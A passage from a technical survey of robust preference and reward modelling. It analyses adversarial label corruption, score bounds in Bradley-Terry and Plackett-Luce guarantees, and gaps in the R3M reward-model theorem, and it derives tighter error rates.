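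The adversary corrupts whole pairs of items rather than individual labels, and may change a corrupted pair's win share by any amount, even if that share summarises thousands of answers. The method needs many comparisons of each pair, because a single comparison gives a win share of 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. The guarantee requires more than 16,000 comparisons of every pair, before including further factors that grow with the number of items.

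The limit on corruption is also severe. With k items, at most k/(1024μ²) of the pairs involving any one item may be corrupted, where μ measures how much the low-rank pattern is concentrated on a few items. Since μ is at least 1 by definition, the theorem allows no corruption with fewer than 1,024 items. For evenly spaced scores, μ² is about 2, so with 10,000 items, up to four of each item's 9,999 pairs may be corrupted.

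Nguyen and colleagues prove a second theorem for data with missing pairs. It also requires each corruption to be no larger than roughly the smallest gap between two scores, divided by the number of items. Ignoring logarithms and constants, this limit is about 0.00001 for 1,000 items and a smallest gap of 0.01, whereas reversing a win share of 88% to 12% changes it by 0.76.

Their simulation far exceeded these limits. In one setting, each of the 500 items had about 100 corrupted pairs, and the method still ranked the items more accurately than maximum likelihood and two other standard methods. However, the corruptions had random signs, so each item's errors partly cancelled out.

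*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) attributes the corruption to the raters. A share η of the answers comes from faithful raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the rest comes from adversarial raters who reverse its probabilities. This is equivalent to flipping labels at random at the rate ε = 1 − η. The adversarial raters cannot concentrate their wrong answers on one item, so they are much less dangerous than the adversary in the example with 20 comparisons.

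If η is known, we can undo the flips on average by subtracting 1 − η from each win share and dividing by 2η − 1. With η = 0.9 and a true win probability of 88%, the observed share is about 80%, and (0.80 − 0.1)/0.8 brings it back to 88%. The division also magnifies the random error. Suh and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to find the top K items grows as 1/(2η − 1)², and that no method can improve on this rate. Compared with having only faithful raters, this means about 1.6 times as many comparisons at η = 0.9 and 25 times as many at η = 0.6.

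If η is unknown, the method must first estimate it, and the upper bound grows as 1/(2η − 1)⁴, which is 625 at η = 0.6. Whether a better method could avoid this increase is an open question. Both results assume that the scores stay within a fixed range and that the compared pairs are chosen at random, so that no item is compared much less often than the others.

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, drop the Bradley-Terry model and let raters differ in almost any way. They choose the ranking that agrees with the most reported preferences. A disagreement counts the same whether the two items are adjacent or at opposite ends of the ranking, so one wrong answer has limited influence. But finding the best ranking is computationally hard in general. The guarantee also requires every rater to be more likely right than wrong on every pair,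 which the adversaries of Suh and colleagues would violate.

An adversary who picks individual comparisons is closer to the sparse-outlier setting. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) study this kind of problem in *Rank aggregation from pairwise comparisons in the presence of adversarial corruptions*. *Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation* (2024) cites their paper.

### Shifts in whole rankings

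The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so the natural place for a shift is the individual choice. Suppose somebody picks item c and leaves a set R of other items. Dividing the top and bottom of the Plackett-Luce probability by e^(r_c) turns it into σ(m), with

m = r_c − log Σ e^(r_j),

where the sum runs over the items j in R. The term log Σ e^(r_j) is called the log-sum-exp of the remaining scores. It is always at least as large as the highest of them, and it acts as the score of a single combined opponent. Each choice is therefore like a comparison with margin m. Adding a shift gives the familiar −log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|, and minimising over δ gives the same loss with a capped slope as in logistic regression. The objective is still convex in the scores and shifts together.

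Ranking four items involves three successive choices among the remaining items, since only one item is left after the third. If the items have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, someone might report them in reverse order, perhaps after misreading the instructions.

| Chosen score | Remaining scores | Log-sum-exp | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 2.4 | −3.4 |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

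All three choices contradict the model, which gives the whole ranking a probability of about 1 in 1,300. One mistake by one person therefore needs three shifts. Splitting the ranking into pairs would raise this to six, because all six pairs are wrong. The number of outliers o is thus 1, 3 or 6, depending on whether we count rankings, choices or pairs.

The count also depends on which item is out of place. If someone puts the worst item first and ranks the others correctly, only the first choice has a negative margin, and one shift is enough. If the only mistake is putting the best item last, all three choices have negative margins (−1.2, −2.0 and −3.0), because each one passes over the best item.

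We can penalise the shifts of a ranking as a group by replacing λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃|) with λ√(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²). The three shifts are then either all zero or usually all non-zero, so a reversed ranking counts as one outlier. They stay at zero as long as √(Σ(1 − σ(m))²), summed over the three choices, is at most λ. This quantity is 1.52 for the reversed ranking, 1.06 for the ranking with only the worst item out of place, and 0.56 for the correct ranking. With λ = 1, the estimator therefore gives non-zero shifts to the first two rankings but not to the correct one. With separate penalties, λ = 1 would set all shifts to zero.

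None of the works named so far proves an error rate for sparse shifts in the Plackett-Luce model, whether the shifts are penalised separately or as a group. The proofs for linear regression do not carry over directly, because the log-sum-exp is not linear in the scores. A proof would also have to assume that no small set of rankings determines an item's place, for the same reason as with pairwise comparisons.

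Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, offer a different remedy called CoarsenRank. They do not assume that a few rankings are wrong. They assume that the data as a whole differ somewhat from what a Plackett-Luce model would produce, and they look for scores that suit any dataset close to the observed one. After some approximation, this amounts to raising the likelihood of every ranking to the same power,

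α/(α + n),

where n is the number of rankings and α is larger the more we trust the model. With α = 1,000 and 5,000 rankings, the power is 1/6, and the data carry the weight of about 833 rankings. However many rankings we collect, their total weight never exceeds 1,000.

The method therefore gives more uncertain estimates than an ordinary fit, but a suspicious ranking, such as a reversed one, keeps the same influence relative to the others. If the prior (the distribution describing our beliefs about the scores before seeing any data) is flat, raising the likelihood to a power does not change the best-fitting scores, because the likelihood still has its maximum in the same place.

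Pan and colleagues report that CoarsenRank produced better rankings than an ordinary Plackett-Luce fit on all four of their datasets and took about as long to compute. The datasets cover the reading difficulty of texts, types of sushi, babies' facial expressions and students' grades for each other's work. Two methods that estimate each rater's reliability did well on the facial expressions, where every rater had given at least 60 answers, but gained little on the other datasets, where many raters had given only a few. The sushi result is the weakest evidence, because its reference ranking came from an ordinary Plackett-Luce fit to the full data.

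## Why the guarantees need bounded scores

The results of Suh and colleagues hold only if the scores stay within a fixed range, and those of Awasthi and colleagues require a bound on the coefficients. Wrong labels are part of the reason, but even honest comparisons contain little information about the distance between two items when it is large, and sometimes they do not determine a finite estimate.

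### Scores that run to infinity

Suppose we compared items A, B and C in pairs, ten times per pair. A won every comparison it was in, and B beat C six times out of ten. The maximum likelihood difference between the scores of B and C is log(6/4), about 0.41. But A has no finite maximum likelihood score, because raising A's score always makes its twenty wins more probable and doesn't change the probability of the other ten results. If C had beaten A once, the maximum would be finite, with A about 2.9 above B and 3.0 above C.

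The same can happen to a whole group of items. Fang and colleagues quote Ford's 1957 theorem that a unique finite maximum exists if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one from the other. In the example, this condition fails when A is in one group and B and C are in the other.

Large score differences make such one-sided records common. Two chess leagues might each play thousands of games internally but only 20 against each other. If the stronger league's player has a score 2 higher than the opponent's in each of those 20 games, that league wins them all with probability 8%. If the difference is 5, the probability is 87%. When one league wins all 20 games, the fitted gap between the leagues is infinite.

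For a reward model with shared parameters, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite if the parameters can keep changing indefinitely in a way that raises at least one margin and lowers none. A neural network that fits every label correctly meets this condition, because doubling all its rewards doubles every margin and so lowers the loss.

We can keep the scores finite by restricting the search to a fixed range, adding a squared (ridge) penalty on the scores, or using a prior. Fang and colleagues mention one prior that has the same effect as adding fictitious results to the data. If we add one invented win for each side, a record of 10–0 becomes 11–1, and the fitted difference is log 11, about 2.4. A record of 1,000–0 gives 6.9. Both values depend on the number of comparisons and on our choice of invented results, and the true difference could be much larger.

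### Curvature

The curvature of the loss −log σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is close to e^(−|m|) for large margins.

| Margin | Curvature | Upsets expected in 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons worth as much as one between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 119 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 6.7 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.05 | 5,500 |

When the difference in scores is large, the curvature nearly equals the probability of an upset, because upsets carry nearly all the information about the size of the difference. A thousand comparisons at a difference of 10 will probably contain no upset, and the data then fit a difference of 10, 12 or infinity about equally well.

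The error bounds rely on strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount. Zhu and colleagues use this property in a simple form in their proof. Let L be the loss averaged over the n comparisons, β the true parameters, v the error of the fit, and γ the smallest curvature that any comparison can have between the true and the fitted parameters. Each row of X is the difference between the covariates of the two items in a comparison.

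1. The fit minimises the loss, so L(β + v) ≤ L(β).
2. The loss curves upwards by at least γ, so L(β + v) ≥ L(β) + ∇L(β)·v + (γ/2)‖Xv‖²/n.
3. Together these give (γ/2)‖Xv‖²/n ≤ −∇L(β)·v.
4. The slope ∇L(β) at the true parameters is an average of random errors with mean zero. With high probability, the right side is therefore at most a constant times √(d/n) · ‖Xv‖/√n.

Dividing both sides by γ‖Xv‖/√n and squaring gives

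‖Xv‖²/n ≤ constant × d/(γ²n).

The left side is the squared error in the score difference, averaged over the comparisons. In linear regression γ is 1 everywhere, so this argument needs no bound on the coefficients. With the logistic loss, γ can be as small as 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)), where M is the largest score difference that the theorem allows. The factor 1/γ² is 16 at M = 0, about 23,000 at M = 5 and almost 500 million at M = 10. If M had no limit, γ could be arbitrarily close to zero and the bound would be worthless. (Large shifts flatten the loss in the same way.)

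### Many items and few comparisons

In classical theory, the number of items is fixed and the number of comparisons grows. In many modern datasets both grow, and each new item may bring only a few comparisons. Theorists therefore look for uniform consistency, meaning that the largest error in any item's score goes to zero. According to Fang and colleagues, Simons and Yao first proved this in 1999 for maximum likelihood when the data contain every pair.

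Such a result cannot hold for every range of scores. Suppose each of 1,000 items meets every other item once, and the best one leads all the others by M. It will lose about 999e^(−M) times, which is 6.7 losses for M = 5, one for M = 6.9, and 0.05 for M = 10. At M = 10, the item will probably finish undefeated, and its estimated score would then be infinite. With k items, the lead must therefore stay below about log k.

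Later work allowed most pairs to be missing, commonly assuming that each pair enters the data with the same probability p. By 2020, proofs for k items needed p to be at least of order (log k)³/k. For 1,000 items, that means about 330 opponents each, ignoring constants. Fang and colleagues report that newer proofs reduce this to order (log k)/k, or about seven opponents each. This is the best possible order, because below it some items typically have no comparisons.

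The fewer comparisons each item has, the smaller the score range a guarantee can allow. An item with a lead of 2 over each of seven opponents has a 41% chance of beating them all. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 24 comparisons, or about 450 if the lead is 5. The number needed grows like e^M for a lead of M, so a theorem that holds at the minimum number of opponents has to assume that the score range is below a constant.

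The error also depends on how well connected the comparison graph is. In 2016, Shah and coauthors proved upper and lower bounds for general comparison graphs, both on the error in the scores and on the error in score differences averaged over the comparisons. The first error can be large even when the second is small. If the players in the 20 games between the two leagues are evenly matched, the estimated gap between the leagues has a standard error of about 0.45. An error of that size hardly affects an average over thousands of games within the leagues, but it shifts every player's score relative to the other league.

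In *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Han and Xu (2023) extend the theory to rankings. The rankings can differ in length, and some items can be compared far more often than others. They prove uniform consistency for estimators that use full rankings, estimators that use only part of each ranking, such as the first choice, and estimators that split rankings into pairs. The conditions on the graph are again close to the minimum in common random designs. But an item that comes first in every ranking also gets an infinite score in the Plackett-Luce model, so well-connected data cannot make up for unbounded scores here either.

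Recording the whole ranking also matters more when scores are spread out. Suppose A has score 5 and B and C both have score 0. If people report only their favourite, A gets about 98.7% of the choices, and B and C get 0.7% each. We would need thousands of answers to tell whether B is better than C. With full rankings, the second choice is almost always between B and C, where the curvature is 0.25.

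### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues apply this theory to reward models. They assume the reward is linear in known features, such as the last-layer outputs of a pretrained language model. They also assume that the feature vector of each prompt-response pair has length at most L and that the coefficient vector has length at most B. Every reward is then between −LB and LB, and no score difference exceeds M = 2LB. They restrict the estimate to coefficient vectors of length at most B as well.

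The bound has two uses in the proof. A minimum always exists within the restricted set, even if one response never loses. And because the true and the fitted parameters both lie in this set, the curvature between them is at least 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)). (The lemma as printed has LB in place of 2LB in this formula, but its proof gives 2LB.)

For full rankings of K responses, γ becomes e^(−2M), and the squared error bound gains a factor of K⁴. In the example with A, B and C, e^(−2M) is about the product of the probabilities that B and C are chosen first. This product is the curvature of the first choice with respect to the difference between B and C. With four responses and M = 2, the factor in front of d/n is about 760,000, compared with 91 if we split the rankings into pairs. But the full ranking model uses the data more efficiently, and Zhu and colleagues describe their dependence on K as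 probably loose, so the sizes of these bounds don't show which method to use.

The theory has a larger gap for real reward models, which are neural networks. If the reward is a smooth but non-linear function of the parameters, the error bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. Part of this term is divided by γ, so that part also grows exponentially with the score range. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove the term.

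A small average error does not guarantee that we pick a good response, because the average gives little weight to rarely compared responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons we collect. They instead judge each policy by the lowest expected reward that is still plausible given the data, which penalizes rarely compared responses. In the four-response problem, the loss then shrinks like 1/√n. But the user must set the width of the plausible range, which is proportional to 1/γ. Ignoring other terms, allowing for M = 5 requires a range about 38 times as wide as at M = 0. So γ affects which response this method chooses, whereas in maximum likelihood it appears only in the guarantee.

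### How much of the exponential factor is necessary

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for choosing responses. It has the same dependence on d and n as their upper bound, but it does not contain γ, so it does not show whether the exponential factor is necessary. Simple arguments show that part of the factor is necessary.

Suppose two items' scores differ by either 10 or 12, and we compare the items 1,000 times. In both cases, the better item wins all 1,000 comparisons with a probability of at least 95%. Because the records then look the same, any estimator of the difference will usually be wrong by 1 or more in at least one case. Any method that uses only direct comparisons needs on the order of e^M of them to distinguish a difference of M from one of M + 2.

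The bound of Zhu and colleagues grows like e^(2M), which is more than this argument requires. The extra factor comes from step 4 of the proof, which allows each label's random error to be as large as 1. At a score difference of 5, the label almost always agrees with the model, and the variance of its error is only 0.0066, the same as the curvature. If every score difference has size M, the usual large-sample formula therefore gives a squared error of d/(γn) instead of d/(γ²n). At M = 5, this multiplies d/n by 150 instead of 23,000.

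The guarantees can be improved further because the logistic loss is self-concordant, meaning that the slope of its curvature is never larger than the curvature itself. Moving a margin by t therefore changes the curvature by at most a factor of e^t. Once every fitted margin is within 1 of its true value, the curvature is at least 37% of its value at the true margin. A proof can then use the actual curvature of each comparison instead of the smallest curvature that M allows. The score range still affects how many comparisons we need before the fit is that close.

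This also shows what we can estimate without a bound. If we multiply each comparison's squared error by its curvature, the average in large samples is d/n for any scores. The errors that this weighting discounts hardly affect the predicted probabilities. Estimating a difference of 5 as 7 is a large error in the scores, but it changes the predicted probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. A user who needs only the probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the data can therefore tolerate large scores much better than one who needs the scores themselves.

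Comparing items with neighbouring scores can remove the exponential factor. Suppose eleven items have scores 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, and we can make 1,000 comparisons. If we use them all on the top and bottom items, we will probably see no upset, and the estimated difference will be infinite. If we instead compare each of the ten neighbouring pairs 100 times, the standard error of the estimated difference between top and bottom is about 0.7. With this design, for a fixed number of comparisons, the squared error grows like M² instead of e^M.

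A dataset of responses of similar quality can therefore be informative even if the full range of rewards is wide. Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives no stronger guarantee for such a dataset, because its M covers every possible pair of responses. Close comparisons also have a disadvantage, since wrong labels are hardest to recognise in them.

If we want only the order of the items, we can count wins. The random error in an item's win share over N comparisons is at most about 1/(2√N), whatever the range of scores. For N = 400, this limit is 2.5 percentage points. When every pair meets equally often, maximum likelihood also ranks the items by their number of wins, because its fitted scores make each item's expected number of wins equal to the actual number. The order therefore remains meaningful even when the top score is infinite.

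But win counts are little help in ordering two items that both beat nearly all the others. If two items have scores of 10 and 11 and the rest are near zero, their win rates against the rest differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. Counting wins also favours items that faced weak opponents because, as Fang and colleagues note, it ignores indirect comparisons.

### Strong preferences and unseen pairs

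*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how large score differences affect predictions for pairs that are not in the data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities that i beats k and that k beats j determine the probability that i beats j, because the score differences add. Xu and Kankanhalli analyze how much this prediction changes when one of the two known probabilities changes slightly.

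A small error in the learned probability that i beats k is multiplied, in the prediction for i against j, by the curvature for i against j divided by the curvature for i against k. This ratio is large when the first pair is close and the second is one-sided. In the paper's example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, so i has a 67% chance against j and the ratio is about 22. If a model learns 98.01% instead of 99%, its prediction for i against j falls to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the printed figure is 96%.

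It is debatable whether 98.01% and 99.99% are nearly the same, since in 10,000 comparisons the first means 199 upsets and the second means one. The sensitivity and the weak error bounds have the same cause: one-sided comparisons leave the score difference uncertain. This uncertainty becomes visible when two large differences nearly cancel. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that replacing the logistic function with another smooth, symmetric function that turns score differences into probabilities does not help, because any such function must flatten out as it approaches 0 and 1.

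Few of the possible cases are extremely sensitive. By their formula, the ratio exceeds 2 for about 7% of all combinations of the two known probabilities and exceeds 10 for 0.3%. These percentages treat all combinations as equally common, but a dataset with many clear-cut preferences would have more sensitive combinations.

Xu and Kankanhalli also argue that rankings of three or more items are more robust, because the Plackett-Luce model has smaller sensitive regions. But this result concerns the probability of a complete ranking. For the same scores, the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models give the same probability that one item beats another, so predictions for pairs remain just as sensitive.

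To test the effect on a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. Relatively small changes in the data moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 100%. However, some of the large changes occurred where the theory predicts no special sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that biases in the language model or difficulties in training caused these. The steps were also too coarse to test the theory closely, because by its formula the preference for the first animal over the third should rise from 0 to 84% within the first step.

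### Keeping rewards small in training

In practice, the size of the rewards depends partly on when training stops. In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts a single margin m that no label contradicts, each step raises m by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(m). The margin then grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links this kind of growth to over-optimisation, in which a reward model becomes worse at judging unfamiliar inputs. The paper traces over-optimisation to the hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes the reward. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss makes the lengths of these vectors vary too much.

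Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pushes the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero. This discourages extreme individual rewards. In all four test scenarios, the penalised models did better on unseen inputs than plain Bradley-Terry models. With high-quality data, the method beat the best earlier 8-billion-parameter reward models by more than 5% on complex preference prediction tasks. Hong and colleagues then used such a reward model to train a language model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of response quality, rose by 7%, while its responses became 40% shorter.

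However, the penalty does not bound the scores as the theorems require. Rewards of 50 and −50 for two responses sum to zero but differ by 100. The penalty mainly controls the overall level of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine, and any effect on the differences is indirect.

The benefit may also depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty with weights from 0 to 0.1, but the final model uses no such penalty. By contrast, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes over-optimisation in DPO and related methods to a lack of reward normalisation. The normalised versions balanced the quality of the generated text and benchmark scores better, but they add a hyperparameter to tune.

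A developer could also bound the scores by capping the rewards. With M = 2, the smallest curvature is 0.105, and the exponential factor in the error bound is modest. But the model cannot predict any preference above 88%. If the true differences exceed the cap, more data will not correct the error. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the true scores satisfy the same bound as the fitted ones.

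## The sparse-outlier reward model and its theorem

A large shift flattens the logistic loss just as a large score difference does, so the guarantee for a reward model with shifts needs a second bound. Bukharin and colleagues' R3M (robust reward modelling for RLHF) is such a model. It targets errors made by careless, untrained or malicious annotators. For example, someone training a household robot might prefer the behaviour that finishes a task fastest and overlook that it could damage property.

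### The model and the algorithm

Before anybody gives a label, the model for a comparison of i with j is

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j + δ).

The shifts are fixed numbers of either sign, and at most o of the n are non-zero. If i is better by 2 and the shift is −4, then i wins with probability σ(−2), or 12%, instead of 88%.

When we fit the model, we already know the label, so we measure the margin m from the item that the label names as preferred. If j wins the comparison above, its margin is −2, and a shift of +4 explains the label. The estimator minimises the sum over all comparisons of

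−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

For a fixed reward model, the best shift is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0),

which is τ − m for margins below τ and zero otherwise, as in logistic regression. Bukharin and colleagues train the network by alternating between the shifts and the reward:

1. Draw some comparisons and compute their margins under the current reward model.
2. Set each shift by the formula.
3. Hold the shifts fixed and take one gradient step on the network's parameters.

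Suppose λ = 0.75, so that τ = −1.10, and a batch contains three labels:

| Margin | Shift | Pull on the reward without shifts | Pull with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| −3 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Each shift depends only on the current margin, so the program doesn't need to store n shifts, and the extra computation is negligible. Because the second step finds the exact minimum over the shifts, the third step is an ordinary gradient step on the logistic loss with its slope capped at λ. Deleting the shifts from the code and capping the slope directly would give the same reward model.

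The printed objective divides the loss by n but not the penalty. With 10,000 comparisons, a λ of 0.5 in that formula would mean a penalty of 5,000 per unit of shift on a single comparison, and no shift would ever lower the objective. The update formula instead treats λ itself as the penalty per unit of shift on each comparison. The experiments do the same, searching λ between 0.1 and 0.9 for robot control and between 0.65 and 0.85 for language models.

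The DPO version computes the margin from the language model's probabilities and leaves everything else unchanged. Training starts at the reference model, where every margin is zero. If λ is at least one half, all shifts are zero at first, and a label gets a nonzero shift only after training has moved the model against it. For β = 0.1 and λ = 0.75, the relative odds of the two responses must have moved against the label by a factor of about 59,000. Because a response contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), small changes per token can multiply to a factor this large. For example, if the odds change by 12% per token over 100 tokens, the total factor is about 83,000.

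### The theorem

For the theory, Bukharin and colleagues consider single responses to prompts and give every prompt-response pair its own free score. The number of such pairs plays the role of d. The theorem has two assumptions:

- At most o shifts are non-zero, and none exceeds C in absolute value.
- The true scores sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most B. The fitted scores must satisfy the same conditions.

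The number of outliers may grow with the data, but B and C must not. The bound on the squares implies that any two scores differ by at most √(2B), which is the score bound M.

The second assumption is very restrictive if read literally. If 1,000 responses have scores of 1 or −1, their squares sum to 1,000, and √(2B) is about 45 even though no two scores differ by more than 2. The proof uses B only to bound the largest score difference, so the rest of this section replaces the assumption with a direct bound M on the differences.

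Let v be the error in the scores and u the error in the shifts. With X as before, Xv lists the errors in the score differences. Write

E² = ‖Xv‖²/n and D² = ‖u‖²/n

for the average squared errors in the score differences and in the shifts. With the penalty set to 1/n on the averaged loss, the theorem states that, with high probability,

E² + D² ≤ (4/γ²)(4o/n + c·d/n),

where c is a constant and

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−a) + e^a), with a = M + C.

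The squared error therefore has the rate (o + d)/n. If there are no more outliers than parameters, this is the same order as the clean-data rate d/n. With 100,000 comparisons and 1,000 free scores, this condition permits up to 1,000 wrong labels. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data, which is true only up to a constant factor.

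If each prompt has two responses that appear in no other comparison, d grows as fast as n and the bound never shrinks. A reward that is linear in a fixed number of features avoids this problem, and the proof also applies to such a reward. The paper suggests an extension to neural networks but does not prove one.

### The proof, lemma by lemma

Let L be the averaged loss without the penalty, r the true scores, δ the true shifts, and r̂ and δ̂ the fitted values. The fit minimises the penalised loss, so

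L(r̂, δ̂) + (λ/n)‖δ̂‖₁ ≤ L(r, δ) + (λ/n)‖δ‖₁.

Four lemmas turn this into the theorem.

**The loss has curvature.** The proof moves from the true values to the fitted ones in two stages, first changing the scores while keeping the true shifts, then changing the shifts while keeping the fitted scores. The loss exceeds its tangent by at least (γ/2)E² in the first stage and at least (γ/2)D² in the second. The printed lemma has γ instead of γ/2, but this error does not affect the theorem.

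**Shifts on clean labels drop out.** On a clean comparison any fitted shift is an error, and each unit of it adds λ/n to the penalty. If λ/n is at least as large as the slope of the loss with respect to any shift, these errors cannot lower the total. Only the errors on the set S of corrupted comparisons remain:

(γ/2)(E² + D²) ≤ 2(λ/n)‖u_S‖₁ + G·E.

Here G measures the slope of the loss with respect to the scores at the true values.

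The slope in a shift δ is below 1/n, because one comparison contributes (1 − σ(m + δ))/n to it and 1 − σ is always less than 1. Setting λ/n to 1/n therefore always satisfies the condition of the previous lemma.

**The slope in the scores is small.** With high probability, G is at most a constant times √(d/n). Bukharin and colleagues take this bound from Zhu and colleagues, who prove it by treating the slope as a sum of independent errors with mean zero and size at most 1.

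The absolute errors on o corrupted comparisons sum to at most √o times their Euclidean length, so ‖u_S‖₁ ≤ √(on)·D. With λ = 1 this gives

(γ/2)(E² + D²) ≤ 2√(o/n)·D + G·E.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most √(4o/n + G²) times √(E² + D²). Dividing and squaring gives the theorem with the printed constant. The paper's own last step is looser by a factor of 4, which makes up for the missing ½.

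### Where the bounds enter

Only the first lemma uses the bounds M and C. In its first stage, the margin plus the true shift can be as large as M + C, and this sum determines how flat the loss is. The second stage requires the same limit at every point between the true and fitted shifts. The two lemmas about slopes don't need these bounds, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, however large the scores or shifts are.

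The paper calls γ a universal constant, but it depends on M and C and is often very small. If M = C = 1, then a = 2 and 1/γ² is about 91. With 1% of the labels corrupt, the outlier term 16o/(γ²n) is about 14.5. But if the true and fitted score differences both lie between −1 and 1, no squared error can exceed 4, so the theorem gives a weaker bound than the assumption it starts from. The outlier term falls below 4 only when less than 0.28% of the labels are corrupt, and the bound also includes the clean-data term.

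A finite C also excludes some wrong labels, including the simplest kind, where an annotator always gives the wrong answer. Any finite shift leaves the right label some chance. For example, at a score difference of 2, a shift of −4 leaves it a 12% chance. We can raise C until the right label has almost no chance, but then the error bound grows roughly like e^(2C). The table shows this trade-off for M = 2, where the squared error cannot exceed 16.

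| C | Chance of the right label, at a difference of 2 | Corruption at which the outlier term reaches 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 label in 3,200 |
| 4 | 12% | 1 in 164,000 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1 in 26 billion |

In linear regression, by contrast, the size of the shifts did not matter.

The proof has two further gaps. First, the estimator constrains the fitted scores but not the fitted shifts, although the curvature lemma requires both to stay within their bounds. With λ = 0.01, for instance, the formula raises the margin plus the shift to at least 4.6. The curvature there is about 0.01, less than a tenth of the lemma's lower bound of 0.105 for M = C = 1.

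The other gap is in the likelihood. The formula behind the theorem gives probability σ(t + δ) to a win for i and σ(−t + δ) to a win for j, where t = r_i − r_j. These add up to 1 only when δ = 0. For t = 2 and δ = −4, they add up to 0.12. This causes no problem when we fit known labels, but the slope lemma needs errors with mean zero, and the errors on the corrupted comparisons don't have mean zero. Changing +δ to −δ in the second probability fixes this, because the two probabilities then add up to 1 and the rest of the proof works as before.

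### The theorem's penalty removes the shifts

The theorem uses a penalty weight of 1/n on a loss that is also divided by n, so the weight per comparison is λ = 1. Both the NeurIPS 2024 version and the preprint by Bukharin and colleagues use this value. The paper does not discuss its effect on the update formula. As λ approaches 1, log(1/λ − 1) falls to minus infinity, so every shift is zero, as it was in logistic regression.

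The theorem therefore describes maximum likelihood with bounded scores, fitted to all n labels as if every one of them were clean.

This also explains why the fitted shifts need no constraint here. They are all zero, so every point between them and the true shifts lies within C.

The theorem's statement about the shifts becomes almost uninformative, because an estimator that reports no outliers satisfies it. If every fitted shift is zero, D² is the average squared size of the true shifts, which is at most C²o/n. This is below the theorem's bound and goes to zero whenever o grows more slowly than n. Bukharin and colleagues state in their abstract that R3M can consistently learn the reward and identify outliers. The theorem supports the claim about learning the reward for an estimator without shifts, but it gives no evidence that R3M can identify outliers.

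The proof also does not require incoherence, which was essential in linear regression, because it sets λ above every possible slope of the loss. This choice of λ works for any comparison graph, but it also removes the shifts.

### The same rate without shifts

If the estimator is maximum likelihood, a direct proof should give the same rate without C. The following argument, which is not in the paper, adapts Zhu and colleagues' proof for clean labels.

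Suppose that every comparison first gets an honest label from the Bradley-Terry model. An adversary who has seen all the data then flips any o of them. This includes the shifted model of R3M with shifts of any size, because such shifts change the labels of at most o comparisons. Let γ_M be the smallest curvature when no score difference exceeds M:

γ_M = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

1. Because the fit minimises the loss and the loss has curvature, (γ_M/2)E² is at most −∇L(r)·v, where L is now the ordinary loss on the recorded labels.
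2. This slope is an average over the comparisons of (label − probability) times the error in the score difference. The label is 1 if i wins and 0 if j wins, and the probability is the true one for i.
3. A flip changes (label − probability) by exactly 1 in absolute value. The slope is therefore the slope for the honest labels plus a contribution from the flips.
4. The honest part is at most G·E, where G² is again of order d/n. The flips contribute at most 1/n times the sum of o absolute errors, which is at most √(o/n)·E.

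Together these give (γ_M/2)E² ≤ (G + √(o/n))·E, and therefore

E² ≤ (8/γ_M²)(G² + o/n).

This is the rate (o + d)/n, and it requires a bound only on the scores. A flip changes the slope by only 1, however strongly it contradicts the model, so the proof doesn't depend on how large a shift would be needed to explain it. With M = 1 and 1% of the labels flipped, the outlier term is 2.1 instead of 14.5.

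We can improve the constant further. Both the true and the fitted score differences lie between −M and M, so no single error exceeds 2M, and the flips contribute at most 2M·o/n. Using this in step 4 gives

E² ≤ 4G²/γ_M² + 8M·o/(γ_M n).

The outlier term now contains 1/γ_M only once. With 1% of labels flipped, it is 0.41 at M = 1 and 1.5 at M = 2, well below the largest possible errors of 4 and 16. The term still grows exponentially with the score range, and at M = 5 it is 60, when the largest possible error is 100.

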